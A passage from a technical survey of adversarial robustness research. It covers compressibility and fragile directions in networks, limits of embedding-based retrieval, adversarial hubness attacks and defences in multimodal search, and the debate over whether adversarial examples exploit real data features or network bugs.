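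Some alignment of this kind would occur without compression. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, point out that each gradient step is a combination of the gradients of the class scores, so with ten classes it lies in a space of at most ten dimensions, whatever the network's singular values are. The effect of compression therefore has to be judged by comparing networks. Barsbey and colleagues examined 100 attacks on each of two CIFAR-10 networks, tracking the 20 strongest singular directions. Attacks on the ordinary network used all 20, while attacks on the compressible network concentrated on a few. On one image, projected gradient descent settled on the strongest direction within six steps. An attack that could only query the network's scores also found the sensitive directions, but took about 200 steps.

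The same pattern appeared in larger fully connected networks, in ResNet18 and two other convolutional networks, and in transformers. Two transformers pretrained on ImageNet were trained further with a penalty that favours neuron compressibility before their accuracy was measured. The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

| Penalty strength | Vision transformer on CIFAR-10: ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Swin transformer on house numbers: ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
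|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are easier to interpret than the other model's because Swin's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so its loss of robustness can't be a side effect of a generally worse classifier. At the two weakest penalties, however, robustness fell by less than three percentage points in both models.

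CLIP, a model that matches images with text, became less robust in the same way after further training on captioned photographs with the penalty. The researchers tested it on ImageNet categories without training it on them. In another experiment, they trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer for CIFAR-10. The more compressible the frozen layers were, the less robust the new classifier was. Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but the compressible ones remained less robust than the others by about as much as before.

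These experiments show that added compressibility makes networks more fragile, but not that compressibility is why ordinary networks fail. The experiments needed the smaller budget because standard networks have almost no robustness to lose at the usual one. A vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples had a robust accuracy of 11.1 per cent at 2/255, 0.2 per cent at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

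### One change for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many images. Barsbey and colleagues predicted that compressibility would produce such perturbations and that larger weights alone would not. A layer's strong directions are the same for every image, whereas an overall increase in weight size makes all directions more sensitive, not just a few.

An experiment tested this with two series of networks, one with increasing neuron compressibility at a fixed weight size and the other with increasing weight size and no compressibility penalty. Both series became easier to attack one image at a time, but only the compressible networks became more vulnerable to universal perturbations. The result also held for ResNet18. In the reverse experiment, training against universal perturbations evened out the strengths of the strongest neurons much more than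 ordinary adversarial training did.

This is probably the best evidence for the theory, because a general decline in the quality of the networks would not explain why the two series differ. But the extra vulnerability in the second series must come from what the networks learn when training holds their weights at a larger size, not from the size itself. The fully connected networks have no biases, so multiplying all the weights of a finished network by 10 would scale every class score equally and leave every prediction unchanged.

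### Does sparsity help or harm?

Other researchers have found that sparse networks, in which many weights are zero, are more robust. Barsbey and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2018) and Liao and colleagues (2022) for this view. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2025), who found that moderate sparsity can improve robustness while extreme sparsity makes networks fragile again.

They reply that it matters which weights are zero. Suppose a neuron's weights have an L2 length of 2. If they are (1, 1, 1, 1), an L-infinity attack of size ε can move the neuron by 4ε, but if they are (2, 0, 0, 0), it can move it by only 2ε. Scattering zeros within rows therefore protects against L-infinity attacks, while removing whole rows concentrates the layer's strength in the remaining neurons. In their experiments, a penalty that produced scattered zeros compensated for the harm from neuron compressibility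 but did nothing to offset the harm from spectral compressibility under L2 attacks.

A compression method can also have more than one effect. The usual penalty for removing whole neurons also shrinks the remaining weights, and in ResNet18 a small amount of it slightly improved robustness before the harm from concentration outweighed the benefit. Even with a version of the penalty designed not to affect overall weight size, ResNet18 and a wider network became slightly more robust at first, though a third network, VGG16, did not. The theory is therefore compatible with the finding that moderate sparsity helps, but it doesn't predict where the benefit ends.

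Barsbey and colleagues also looked at two pruning methods that other researchers designed to preserve robustness. Neither explicitly limits how far a layer can stretch a change, yet both produced smaller worst-case L-infinity stretches than ordinary pruning. One involves no adversarial training, so adversarial training can't fully explain the smaller stretches.

A compressible network may still be the better choice for someone who has to prune heavily. The researchers adversarially trained two ResNet18 networks, one with a compressibility penalty and one without. Before pruning, the network without the penalty was more accurate and more robust, but it deteriorated much faster than the compressible one as they removed more filters (the convolutional equivalent of neurons). Even with further training after pruning, robust accuracy still fell faster than ordinary accuracy. Penalising inequality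 among the strongest filters helped, as did removing the same share of total weight from each layer rather than the same number of filters.

### Small mixtures in every neuron

In all these experiments, a designer imposed the compression. Training can also produce an oversensitive direction without any penalty, by merging features that the network should keep apart. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved this in *Feature Purification* for a two-layer ReLU network. Each input is a sum of a few features from a large set with orthogonal directions, and a weighted sum of the features determines the label. There are as many dimensions as features, so the features don't have to overlap. Gradient descent still produces a network that is almost perfect on natural inputs and almost always wrong under attack, even with weight decay and unlimited training data.

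Each useful neuron learns mainly one feature but also picks up a little of all the others. This happens because a gradient step moves a neuron's weights towards whatever correlates with the label, and the weighted sum of all the features always correlates with it. With d features, of which about k are present at a time, each unwanted component is roughly k/d as large as the main one. Allen-Zhu and Li call the sum of these unwanted components a dense mixture.

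Suppose each natural input contains 25 of 10,000 features, with values of 0.2 or −0.2, so that its length is 1. If each unwanted component is 25/10,000, or 0.0025, the mixture typically adds 0.0025 × 0.2 × √25 = 0.0025 to a neuron's reading, which is negligible. An attacker can instead spread a change of length 1 over all 10,000 features, changing each by 0.01 in the direction that increases the reading. That adds 0.0025 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 0.25, a hundred times as much. Natural inputs never contain thousands of features at once, so ordinary training creates no pressure to remove the mixture.

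The mixture is also nearly the same in every neuron, so components too small to notice in any one neuron add up to a single very sensitive direction. If there is one neuron per feature and we ignore the ReLU, the weight matrix in the example has singular values of about 1 in every direction except that of the mixture, where the value is about 1 + 10,000 × 0.0025 = 26.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training makes the network robust by removing the mixtures while leaving the main features almost unchanged, a process they call feature purification. In an experiment with ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from zero to more than 42 per cent, although most neurons' weights still pointed in nearly the same directions as before. That fits the theory, but a small change in weights could also improve robustness in other ways. The proof also depends on the structure of the data,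 and they note that on some simpler datasets ordinary training finds the most robust classifier.

### Averaging under coarse labels

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a more drastic kind of merging. Its data form k clusters in d dimensions, and each of the two classes contains about half of the clusters. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length √d. The paper proves that gradient descent gives every neuron for a class nearly the same weights, proportional to the average of that class's cluster centres, even though a network could learn a separate detector for each cluster. The trained weight matrix therefore has only about two strong directions, however many clusters there are.

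One of their experiments used 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, with five clusters in each class. If we ignore the noise around the centres, an attacker can fool the averaging network by subtracting a tenth of every centre in the true class and adding a tenth of every centre in the other. These ten changes are at right angles to each other, so their combined length is √(3,072/10), or about 17.5. The distance between two centres is √(2 × 3,072), or about 78.4, so an ideal classifier, with its boundary halfway between them, would withstand changes of up to 39.2. With 100 clusters, a change of about 5.5 would fool the averaging network, while the ideal classifier would still withstand changes of up to 39.2. In general, averaging reduces robustness by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of clusters.

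Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 50,000 did not prevent the averaging, but using finer labels did. When the network had to identify each example's cluster, gradient descent learned a separate detector for each cluster. Adding up the probabilities of the clusters in each class then gave a two-class classifier with the best possible robustness, up to a constant factor. Li and colleagues also constructed a fragile network that labels every cluster correctly, so finer labels don't guarantee robustness and only change which solution gradient descent finds.

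To test this on photographs, Li and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into two groups of five, then trained one ResNet18 on the two groups and another on all ten classes. The network trained with ten labels was more robust at telling the two groups apart. The same was true for telling odd digits from even ones. In the artificial task, adversarial training also separated the clusters, but it did so less completely than finer labels and gave slightly less robustness.

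The theorem assumes very small initial weights and at least on the order of k¹⁰ dimensions. Averaging still occurred in experiments with far fewer dimensions, but not when the initial weights or the learning rate were larger. It is unclear how much of the usual fragility coarse labels explain, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are fragile even though they already train on ten labels. These networks may average subgroups within each class, such as different kinds of dog, but the experiments don't test that.

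### Compressing the image instead

In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) use "compression" to mean compressing the image, with the network left unchanged. They compress images using JPEG or one of two methods that keep only an image's strongest components, then attack the compressed images. They propose that compression makes attacks more effective by moving images closer to the decision boundary. For 100 correctly classified images, stronger JPEG compression reduced the share of nearby points that the network labelled correctly.

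Evans and colleagues describe the attack budgets for ordinary and JPEG-compressed images as identical, but their default settings differ. The one-step attack can change ordinary images by 0.01 and JPEG images by 0.02. For projected gradient descent, the defaults are 2/255 (about 0.008) with five steps on ordinary images and 0.02 with ten steps on JPEG images. At matching budgets, compression has a small effect. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy under a one-step attack of 0.02 was 42.1 per cent on ordinary images and 38.2 per cent on JPEG images. At 0.08, it was 4.5 and 3.8 per cent.

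The comparison is unfair even when the attack budgets match, because JPEG alters the image before the attacker's budget is applied. On ImageNet, strong JPEG compression alone lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 67.3 to 54.7 per cent. The figures are also inconsistent, since the same 10.03 per cent accuracy appears for a one-step budget of 0.03 in one place and 0.06 in another. When Evans and colleagues compressed CIFAR-100 images after the attack, accuracy recovered from 23.4 to 45.9 per cent, presumably because JPEG discarded part of the attacker's change. None of these results is evidence about whether a network's own weights are too concentrated.

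### Unequal stretch without overlap

Oversensitive directions and interference are easy to confuse because both can result from a shortage of dimensions. But two matrices can have the same singular values while their features overlap differently. Suppose one layer represents four features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and another uses (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both matrices have two singular values of √2, so neither layer is more sensitive in one direction than in another. In the first layer, the features form opposite pairs, so the interference is negative and a ReLU removes it. In the second, every feature has an overlap of 0.71 with at least one other, and this positive interference passes through the ReLU.

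A layer can also have unequal singular values without interference. If it keeps four features at exact right angles but responds to one of them ten times as strongly as to the others, one of its singular values is ten times the rest. Adding dimensions would not make this layer less sensitive, whereas in the crowded layers it would give the features room to separate.

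## What similarity measured by angle cannot represent

Extra dimensions give features more room, but many systems compare two items using only the angle between their vectors. A text search system turns each query and document into a vector, called an embedding, and returns the documents whose embeddings have the highest cosine with the query's. Face-recognition systems compare photographs in the same way, and CLIP compares images with captions. If angles cannot represent some real relationships, these systems must make errors no matter how long they train, though those errors would not necessarily help an attacker.

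### What an angle leaves out

The cosine ignores length, so these systems usually divide every vector by its length. The representations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). If the coordinates measure features, the second item has twice as much of each, but normalising keeps only the ratio. Length also determines how easily a perturbation rotates a vector. A perturbation of length 0.5 at right angles to the vector rotates (3, 4) by 5.7 degrees and (6, 8) by only 2.9, but the normalised vectors no longer show which item is more fragile.

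Measuring similarity by angle discards each vector's length. This is mild lossy compression, because it removes one number from a list of hundreds. A designer who needs the lengths of document vectors for ranking can keep their effect by adding one coordinate to every vector. The coordinate is zero for queries, and for documents it is set so that all their vectors have the same length.

Symmetry is more restrictive. The angle between two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't represent a one-way relationship such as "every poodle is a dog". Designers can represent such relationships by giving each item two vectors, one for when it is the start of a relationship and one for when it is the end. *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* (2026) analyses embeddings of this kind. Face recognition doesn't need the second vector, since "is the same person as" is symmetric.

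Similarity by angle is also nearly transitive. If a and c are each within 30 degrees of b (a cosine of at least 0.87), they are within 60 degrees of each other (a cosine of at least 0.5). Suppose b is a web page about tax law for restaurants, a is a query about tax law, and c is a query about cooking. If the queries are at right angles because their subjects are unrelated, the page can't be within 30 degrees of both. If it is equally close to both, the smallest possible angle is 45 degrees, a cosine of 0.71. A page that covers k unrelated subjects equally has a cosine of 1/√k with each, which is 0.5 for four subjects and 0.1 for a hundred.

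The near-transitivity constraint weakens quickly as similarity falls. A cosine of 0.31 corresponds to 72 degrees, so two captions that both match an image at that level can be up to 144 degrees apart. Matching images and captions in image-text models often have similarities of about this level, so the constraint hardly restricts these models.

### Which sets of documents a query can return

Suppose the embeddings of four documents lie on a circle. A query also points somewhere on the circle, and its two best matches are always neighbours. The documents form six pairs but only four pairs of neighbours, so no query can return the other two pairs. With 46 documents, queries could return only 46 of the 1,035 pairs. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit for any number of dimensions.

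The original version of the proof used a quantity called sign rank. For example, with three documents, each relevant to one query, we write a plus for relevant and a minus for irrelevant.

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | + | − | − |
| Query 2 | − | + | − |
| Query 3 | − | − | + |

A system reproduces this pattern if relevant documents get positive scores and irrelevant ones get negative scores. Each score is a dot product of two d-dimensional vectors, so the matrix of scores has a rank (number of independent rows) of at most d. The sign rank is the lowest rank of any matrix with the right signs, so d must be at least that large. In a matrix of rank 1 with no zeros, any two rows have identical or opposite signs, which isn't true of the rows here. Rank 2 is enough, because if the documents are 120 degrees apart and each query points at its own document,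 the scores are 1 for relevant documents and −0.5 for irrelevant ones.

A fourth document with its own query raises the sign rank to 3. In a plane, a query gives a positive score to everything less than 90 degrees away, so it can isolate a document only if the arc through that document from one neighbour to the other is more than 180 degrees. If the documents are numbered in order round the circle, documents 1 and 3 both have 2 and 4 as neighbours. The two arcs between 2 and 4 add up to 360 degrees, so they can't both exceed 180.

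If no query has more than k relevant documents, the sign rank never exceeds 2k + 1, so that many dimensions are enough for a collection of any size. This result dates from 1985, and Weller and colleagues acknowledge it in an appendix. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for several measures of similarity, including cosine, in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval*.

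Any number of documents can be placed on a circle so that each is the top result for a query that points at it, but the scores can become almost equal. With ten evenly spaced documents, the best score is 1 and the next is 0.81, but with 1,000 the next is 0.99998. The main theorem of Weller and colleagues therefore requires every relevant document to score at least 2γ above every irrelevant one.

Suppose query A should return document a but not b, and query B should return b but not a. Query A scores a at least 2γ above b, and query B does the reverse. Two documents of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the two queries have to be at least 2γ apart to produce such different scores. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes shows that there can be at most (1 + 1/γ) to the power d different sets, so

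d ≥ log(number of sets) / log(1 + 1/γ).

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, a system needs at least 12 dimensions to return every pair, 52 to return every set of ten, and 425 to return every set of a hundred.

The last figure is misleading, because no number of dimensions would be enough. If the documents are all at right angles to one another, the best query for k of them points along their average, which gives each a score of 1/√k and the rest a score of 0. Wang and colleagues show that in a large collection no arrangement in any dimension does noticeably better for every set. For sets of a hundred, the largest possible gap is about 0.1, but the example requires 0.2. The same formula rules out a gap of 0.2 once k exceeds about 25, and this limit comes from comparing unit vectors by angle, whatever their dimension.

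In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved the more encouraging result that a system can come close to the best possible gap with a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents. For small k, growing from a million documents to a billion increases the number of dimensions needed by only about half.

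### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues also built a test collection called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what invented people like. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing and has exactly two correct documents. These correct pairs include nearly every pair that can be formed from 46 of the documents. Models that use one vector per document struggled to get even 20 per cent of the correct documents into their top 100 results.

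The models did better when the collection contained only those 46 documents, but still not well. The table gives the share of correct documents that five models placed in their top two, with full and truncated embeddings. Random guessing would score 4.3 per cent.

| Model | 32 dimensions | 512 dimensions | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 6.1% | 27.0% | 54.3% (4,096) |
| GritLM | 7.8% | 21.8% | 38.4% (4,096) |
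| Gemini Embed | 6.3% | 23.3% | 33.7% (3,072) |
| E5-Mistral | 7.9% | 22.2% | 29.5% (4,096) |
| Qwen3 Embed | 8.3% | 16.1% | 19.0% (4,096) |

Five dimensions are enough for pairs in principle, and cutting an embedding short harms models that weren't trained for it, so the trend doesn't establish that dimension is the problem. In another experiment, a model with 32 dimensions placed 85.5 per cent of the correct documents in its top two after training on the test queries themselves, which shows that even a small embedding can represent most of the correct matches. When trained on similar queries about other things, every version of that model, up to 1,024 dimensions, scored about 1 per cent or less. Ordinary training evidently doesn't teach the model to use its dimensions in a way that carries over to new queries.

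Weller and colleagues tried to remove the effects of language by optimising the vectors directly. The maximum number of documents this could handle grew roughly as the cube of the dimension, and they extrapolated to a limit of 250 million documents for 4,096 dimensions. But when Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training loss, about five dimensions were enough for almost any number of documents, so the cubic growth was due more to the original training method than to geometry.

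Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, likewise argue that dimension alone can't explain the failures on LIMIT. Ordinary tasks seem to be even further from the limit set by dimension. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) cites tests of six text encoders on 26 tasks, in which randomly removing half the dimensions lowered performance by less than 10 per cent.

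Other designs did much better on the 46 documents. A model that keeps several vectors per document scored 83.5 per cent, and BM25, an old word-matching method, scored 97.8 per cent. BM25's score fell sharply when the researchers replaced words with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all the documents and queries together, answered every query correctly. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) later used LIMIT to test systems that generate a document's identifier instead of comparing embeddings.

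Using several vectors also has theoretical advantages in some cases. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs relevance patterns for which the dimension of a single vector must grow exponentially, even with no required gap. By the 2k + 1 rule, some queries in such a pattern must have exponentially many relevant documents, so the result has little bearing on searches with only a few right answers.

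### From unavoidable errors to nearby ones

A model's unavoidable errors can be far from the inputs it handles correctly, as the four documents on a circle show. If neighbouring documents are exactly 90 degrees apart, no query can return two opposite documents, so the system fails on a third of all pairs. But a query for two neighbours points midway between them, which gives them scores of 0.71 and the other two −0.71. An attacker would have to turn this query by 45 degrees to change the result, so the system is robust on the pairs it can return.

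Getting from the limit to an attack takes two further premises. The gaps between scores have to be small for ordinary inputs, and the encoder, the network that computes the embeddings, has to let a small change to the input move the embedding far enough in a harmful direction. Bangachev and colleagues combine gap and sensitivity in one guarantee. Suppose relevant documents score at least m above some threshold and irrelevant ones at least m below it, and the encoder's Lipschitz constant is L. Then no change to the input smaller than

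m / L

can alter the result. The embedding moves by less than m, and since the documents have length 1, every score also changes by less than m. A small value of m/L leaves room for an attack but doesn't prove that one exists, because the encoder may be insensitive in the directions that would do harm.

There is good evidence that the gaps between top search scores are small in practice. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that quantization, which rounds a model's numbers to save memory, changed 14 to 46 per cent of top search results even in models that kept their classification accuracy. The top result is certain to stay on top only if its lead exceeds twice the largest rounding error, since rounding can lower the best score and raise the next one. Zhou and colleagues' explanation, which doesn't involve a shortage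 of dimensions, is that training compares each correct document with only a sample of wrong ones and so does nothing to separate the top two.

### Hubs

Hubness is the tendency of a few points in a high-dimensional space to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. Most pairs of directions in such a space are nearly orthogonal, so their cosines fall in a narrow range, and a point slightly closer to the average direction of the data can rank above other points for many queries.

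The size of this advantage follows from c, the average of the query vectors. If every query has length 1, a unit vector along c has an average cosine with the queries equal to the length of c, and the average cosine between two queries is the square of that length. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured these cosines in ImageBind, which embeds text, images and audio in one space. Captions had an average cosine of 0.219 with one another, which predicts an average cosine of 0.47 between the captions and a vector along c. The measured value was 0.454. An image and its own caption had an average cosine of only 0.311, so an image embedded along c would be closer to a typical caption than that caption's own image is.

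Natural images don't reach the centre, but Zhang and colleagues found that altered ones can get close. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions, then used projected gradient descent to alter an arbitrary image so that the cosine between its embedding and that average increased. They limited the alteration to an L-infinity change of 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. They then added the image to a collection of 5,000 photographs and searched it with 25,000 captions. In ImageBind, the altered image was the top result for more than 21,000 captions (85.1 per cent), while the strongest natural hub was the top result for 102. With a limit of 8/255, the altered image was still the top result for 62.8 per cent. In three other models, the share ranged from 62.0 to 97.6 per cent at the 16/255 limit.

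An attacker can also target a single subject. Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters by meaning and built hubs for individual clusters. Each hub was the top result for every caption in its target cluster, but for only 8.6 per cent of captions overall. Hubs aimed at captions containing a particular word were less effective, ranking first for 28.6 per cent of those captions.

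Query-bank normalisation, a defence against hubs, compares each image with a stored set of typical queries and lowers the scores of images that match too many of them. It reduced the success rate of universal hubs from 85.1 per cent to zero, but hubs aimed at a cluster still succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time because few of the stored queries concern that cluster's subject. The system must also repeat the calculation whenever someone adds an image. A version that needs less computation left universal hubs among the top ten results for 45.2 per cent of captions. Another defence is to transform the images, for example by blurring or compressing them. This lowered the accuracy of ordinary searches by an average of 14.1 per cent, and attackers who allowed for the transformations still succeeded 24.6 per cent of the time.

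*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) looks for hubs instead of making them harmless. Its scanner runs many sample queries, counts how often each item appears near the top of the results, and flags outliers. It found 90 per cent of the planted hubs when it could flag 0.2 per cent of the items, and all of them at 0.4 per cent. Scanning each subject separately found all the targeted hubs that the general scan had missed. The scanner is useful to someone who controls the collection, but it leaves the encoder as easy to manipulate as before.

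### What makes the hub attack possible

The hub attack satisfies both premises but does not depend on the dimension limit. Each caption has one correct image, so k is 1, and three dimensions would be enough in principle. The gaps are small because captions share an average direction and match their own images only loosely.

The attack also depends on the encoder's sensitivity. In ImageBind, a random image has an average cosine of 0.014 with the captions, and an attacked image has 0.392. Dividing both by 0.454 gives their cosines with the centre, which correspond to angles of about 88 and 30 degrees. A barely visible change therefore turns the embedding by at least 58 degrees, a distance of about 0.97 between unit vectors. If we measure the input by its largest pixel change, L is at least 0.97/(16/255), or about 15. Even a comfortable margin of 0.1 would then guarantee safety only for pixel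 changes up to about 1.6/255. A less sensitive encoder could have the same centre and the same loose matches, but the attacker could not reach the centre within the budget.

The gaps also matter in searches that use a photograph as the query. With the same encoder and budget, hubs in a collection of bird photographs were the top result for only 5.5 per cent of queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because images lie closer to other images than to text, so a similarity high enough to rank first in a search by caption is often too low to rank first in a search by image. The bird collection was also much smaller, with 200 photographs, so the comparison isn't exact. The hubs still reached the top ten for 87.7 per cent of queries, which suggests that the attack moved them towards the centre here too, but that closer correct matches ranked above them.

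## The view that attacks use real patterns in the data, and why attacks transfer

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that a network under attack is often responding to patterns that do help predict the right answer, whereas most of the explanations so far assume that the attacker pushes along a direction that has little to do with it. Photographs contain patterns that predict the labels of new images but are too faint for people to see. Training rewards only accuracy, so networks use these patterns alongside visible ones such as ears and tails, and an attacker can overwrite a faint pattern with a small change. A network that relied on faint patterns would be fragile even if it had plenty of dimensions and no overlap between its features.

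### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In superposition research a feature is usually a direction in a representation. Ilyas and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if

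average of [the smallest y × f(x + δ) within the budget] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero, where the attacker picks the worst δ for each input. A useful feature is non-robust if this second average falls below zero.

Suppose an input has two coordinates. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, the first coordinate has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.89, so the second is the better predictor even though its averages are closer together. An attacker who spends an L2 budget of 0.2 on either coordinate can reduce the first value to 0.57, which leaves that coordinate robust, or the second to −0.89, which makes it point to the wrong class.

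The most accurate classifier for these data weights each coordinate by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40. It is right on 98.7 per cent of natural inputs but only 9 per cent under attack. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right on 84 per cent of natural inputs and 79 per cent under attack. The more accurate classifier is fragile because it is the best one for the task it was given, not because it has overfitted or run out of dimensions.

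Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for data of this kind in general, adversarial training acts as if the data varied more in every direction. This has the largest effect in the directions where the data vary least, so the model puts less weight on faint coordinates.

The inputs hardly vary along the second coordinate, so it is nearly an off-data direction. Tanay and Griffin attributed steep weights along such directions to overfitting. Here the steep weight is justified, because the small variation predicts the label. The two accounts therefore differ on whether what a network learns along these directions generalizes to new images, which an experiment can test.

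### Training on altered images

Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from another image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network's last representation before the class scores matched that of the training image. They gave the result the training image's label. The new dataset should contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. As a control, they built a second dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each dataset without any attacks and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

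| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on CIFAR-10 | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training produced a partly robust network when only the images were changed, so the training method alone can't explain fragility. But at the larger perturbation budget, training on the robust dataset gives well under half the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The gap is wider for L-infinity attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found robust accuracy of 2.0 per cent at 8/255, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training.

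In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues attacked each training image, with an L2 budget of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled the image with that class. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled as a cat. To a person, every label looks wrong. A new network trained on these images still correctly classified 63.3 per cent of ordinary, correctly labelled test images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figure was 87.9 per cent.

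In that version the attacker chose the wrong class at random. An attack might have left a slight visible trace of that class, and the new network could have learned from it. A stricter version always used the next class in the list, so the visible content of each class was paired with the next class's label. A network that learned from the visible content would label ordinary test images as the next class and score close to zero. But the network trained on these images chose the correct class 43.7 per cent of the time and the next class 16.2 per cent. When the researchers made the attacked images with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network chose the correct class 5.8 per cent of the time and the next class 65.5 per cent.

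Crawford and colleagues replicated both versions, with accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 per cent. This is strong evidence that ordinary attacks are not just accidents of one network's weights. In Melamed and colleagues' theorem, the off-data part of an attack depends on the network's random initial weights. Changes like that would contain no information about cats, so a second network couldn't learn to recognise cats from them.

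### Attacks that carry no pattern

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some attacks work without using real patterns in the data. The method uses ten more networks of the same design as the target, trained from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack pushes the target towards the wrong class and the other ten towards the right one. This should remove from the attack any pattern that all the networks associate with the wrong class.

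Nakkiran tested whether these attacks fooled a freshly trained network, and also repeated the experiment in which every attacked image gets the next class's label.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target | Fools a new network | After training on attacked images: correct class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
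| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The special attacks fooled their target network almost every time, but a new network trained on the resulting images learned nothing about the classes the attacks imitated. Even the ordinary L-infinity attack gave a weaker result than Ilyas and colleagues found, because the new network classified images by their visible content more often than by the faint patterns.

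Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 then altered its predictions on almost all test images. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so overfitting caused the fragility in this case.

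Another objection is to the definition itself, which Nakkiran called vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary illustrates this. If all data have y = 0, then x and x + 100y are equally useful, but a tiny change in y can reverse the sign of x + 100y. Under the definition, x + 100y is a useful non-robust feature even though the data contain no pattern in y.

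Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes such cases. They argue that the retraining experiments rule these cases out as the full explanation, because a network couldn't learn to classify ordinary images from changes in y alone. They also say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from real patterns, only that enough do for the problem to remain after every "bug" is fixed. On this view, the two kinds of attack coexist, and the open question is how common each is.

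Crawford and colleagues tried to measure this. They attacked one network and checked how much the attack changed the average output of four others, trained in the same way from different starting weights. They divided that change by the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the other networks also assign the image to a different class, and a value near 0 means the attack affects only its target. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3 per cent of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6 per cent at 3/255, 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255.

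By this measure, nearly all attacks at the usual budget use real patterns. However, projected gradient descent tends to use the whole budget, so it may overwrite a pattern even when a smaller change that left the pattern intact would have been enough. The measure is also partly circular, because if networks of the same design share a flaw unrelated to the data, an attack on that flaw would change all their outputs and be counted as using a real pattern.

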